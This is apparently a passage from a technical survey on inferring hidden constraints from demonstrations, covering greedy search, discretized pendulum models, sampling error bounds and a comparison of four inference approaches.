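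*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) reports a failure that seems to have come from the agent's training. The paper's method, SCOPIL, averaged 0.087 violations, while inverse constrained reinforcement learning averaged 0.52 on one constraint and 1.02 on another, which concerned movement around a circle. The paper attributes the higher figure to mode collapse, in which an agent settles on too few of the demonstrated ways of doing a task. SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, satisfied the circle constraint because it kept its behaviour more varied.

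The greedy step can't fully explain the errors either. In tests by Shah and colleagues, two methods that both add constraints greedily differed about ninefold in error on the same 5-by-5 grid.

### How the choice of grid affects greedy inference

In a continuous environment, the learner must approximate how often the nominal agent would touch each candidate constraint, and a poor approximation can change the inferred constraints even if the search is perfect. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* examines this with a simulated pendulum whose state is an angle and an angular velocity. The candidate constraints are 100 regions, ten along each axis, all the same size because a larger region can explain more missing behaviour just by being larger.

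To build a finite model, the researchers divided the state space into 100, 400, 900 or 1,600 cells. From the centre of each cell, they simulated each of nine torque levels for a fixed time step and recorded the cell where the pendulum ended. They also recorded every candidate region it crossed on the way, so that the model pendulum couldn't jump over a constraint.

Finer grids predicted the motion more accurately, with little benefit beyond 900 cells. They improved constraint inference only slightly, mostly between 100 and 400 cells. With a suitable time step, even the 100-cell grid was enough for the true constraint to rank, on average, among the five most likely of the 100 candidates after nine demonstrations. The learner doesn't need to predict the pendulum's exact path, only roughly how often it would enter each region.

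The 100-cell grid failed with a time step of 0.2 seconds because the model pendulum often stayed in the same cell when it should have moved. Each cell spans 1.2 radians per second of velocity, and the pendulum can accelerate by at most 3 radians per second squared, so in 0.2 seconds its velocity can change by at most 0.6, which takes it only from the centre of a cell to the edge. If it is moving slowly, it can't reach the next range of angles either. Both true constraints covered velocities from 0 to 1.2, where the model pendulum gets stuck. A more thorough search would not have corrected this error.

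The researchers also tested a pendulum of variable length, which is a simplified model of a person standing up. They hope this model could help to diagnose back pain. Its state has four dimensions, and the true constraint didn't line up with any candidate region. After five demonstrations, the two most likely candidates closely matched the true constraint.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022) removed the grid of states. They trained an agent to imitate the noisy nominal demonstrator, ran it 10,000 times on the pendulum and counted how often it entered each region. Their method was about as accurate as the grid for a constraint near the pendulum's stable resting position, and more accurate for one in an unstable region, where small errors in the motion grow.

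Stocking and colleagues also tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that a person steered by remote control around a marked obstacle. The learner had 28 candidate regions along the road and made a separate inference from each of seven drives. It chose the region closest to the obstacle three times and a neighbouring region four times. They explain that in those four drives the driver turned slightly earlier than necessary. The search didn't cause these errors, because the learner had ranked all 28 candidates. The learner modelled the driver as caring only about reaching the goal and staying in the lane, so it treated a safety margin as part of the obstacle.

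### Whether noise breaks greedy search

Errors in estimated probabilities may weaken the theoretical guarantee of greedy search. Hassidim and Singer (2016), in *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, proved that if an adversary can change the reported value of each set by a small percentage, no efficient algorithm, including greedy search, can guarantee much more than about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best value when there are $n$ items. The result applies even to coverage problems.

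Suppose greedy search has already removed half of the probability mass. One candidate would remove a further 0.04 and another would remove nothing, so the true totals are 0.54 and 0.50. If each total is estimated separately, with an error of up to 10 per cent, the estimates could be 0.49 and 0.55, and the search would choose the candidate that removes nothing.

This can't happen if the learner calculates every value from the same estimated distribution of trajectories. The useless candidate closes only trajectories that are already closed, so its measured gain is exactly zero. More generally, let $\hat m(C)$ be the mass that $C$ removes under the estimated distribution. Like $m(C)$, it is the sum of the weights of the trajectories that $C$ closes, so maximizing it is still a coverage problem, with slightly wrong weights. Greedy search therefore keeps its full guarantee for $\hat m$.

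If $\hat m$ is within $\delta$ of the true mass for every set, the greedy set $\hat C$ and the best set $C^*$ of the same size satisfy

$$m(\hat C) \;\geq\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) m(C^*) - \left(2 - \frac{1}{e}\right)\delta.$$

The greedy set's estimated mass is at least 63 per cent of the best estimated mass, which is at least $m(C^*) - \delta$. The greedy set's true mass is at most $\delta$ below its estimated mass. If the best set removes 0.9 and $\delta$ is 0.05, greedy search is guaranteed to remove at least 0.49, compared with 0.57 if it had the exact distribution.

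Sampling can make $\delta$ small even though there are exponentially many sets. Stocking and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that a single estimate from $n$ samples has at most a $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$ chance of being off by more than $\epsilon$. Summing this bound over all $2^{81}$ sets of cells on the 9-by-9 grid shows that, with 95 per cent probability, 10,000 samples from the correct nominal model give estimates within 0.055 for every set. This argument requires the learner to reuse the same samples in every round and discard the trajectories that its chosen constraints rule out. If it trained a new agent each round, the errors would no longer come from one distribution and the argument wouldn't apply.

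Sampling is less reliable when few trajectories are left. If the constraints chosen so far remove 99 per cent of the probability mass, only about 100 of the 10,000 samples remain for ranking the remaining candidate constraints. A nearly perfect agent causes the same difficulty because it almost never strays from the best path. Stocking and colleagues suggest sampling from an agent that makes more mistakes and reweighting the results.

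A wrong model is more dangerous, because further sampling doesn't reduce $\delta$. If the model predicts that one traveller in ten will take a hill road and the true figure is one in a hundred, $\delta$ is at least 0.09 however many trajectories the learner simulates. Greedy search may then choose constraints that score well under the wrong distribution, and exact search would have the same problem.

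### Comparing greedy search with the best possible set

No published experiment seems to compare greedy search with the exact optimum of the same likelihood. Comparisons between the main approaches usually change the objective or the data along with the search, so they can't isolate the effect of greedy choices. A direct comparison on a small grid would take only minutes.

Even without that experiment, a learner in a deterministic environment can calculate an upper bound on how much its greedy search has lost. Because of diminishing returns, no set of $k$ constraints can remove more than the mass removed by the greedy set plus the $k$ largest gains still available from single constraints. In the example with seven routes, greedy search had removed 0.75 after choosing gravel and private land. Adding marsh would have removed another 0.15, and none of the other constraints would have removed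 anything further, so no pair could remove more than 0.90. The best pair, private land and marsh, removes 0.90. The calculation shows the most a better search could gain, but not whether the constraints are real.

The table summarises how the four approaches usually fail and what more computation can do about it.

| Approach | Typical error | Direction of the error | What extra computation buys | Guarantee that remains |
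|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Keeps an early false constraint, or stops before finding constraints that matter only together | Too strict just outside the demonstrated area, too lax where agents rarely go | More rounds and more accurate probabilities | At least 63 per cent of the best possible mass for the same number of constraints, if the environment is deterministic and the nominal model is right |
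| Exact search in a restricted family | Assumes the wrong shape or too few shapes | Undecided where evidence is thin, but confidently wrong in either direction if the family is wrong | Finer cells, more shapes and more points tested | Its certified conclusions are correct if the family contains the true constraint and the demonstrators behave as assumed |
| Trained constraint function | Settles on a poor optimum, or confuses unfamiliar behaviour with forbidden behaviour | Often too strict, though agents trained on it may still break the true constraint | More training and more random starting points | None for the inferred constraint when the function is a neural network |
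| Distribution over constraint sets | Misses a distant explanation, or mostly repeats its prior | Overconfident if the sampler gets stuck, and as strict or lax as the prior where data are thin | Longer runs and more starting points | Sampling approaches the true posterior in the long run, which is only as good as the prior and the likelihood; variational methods lack this guarantee |
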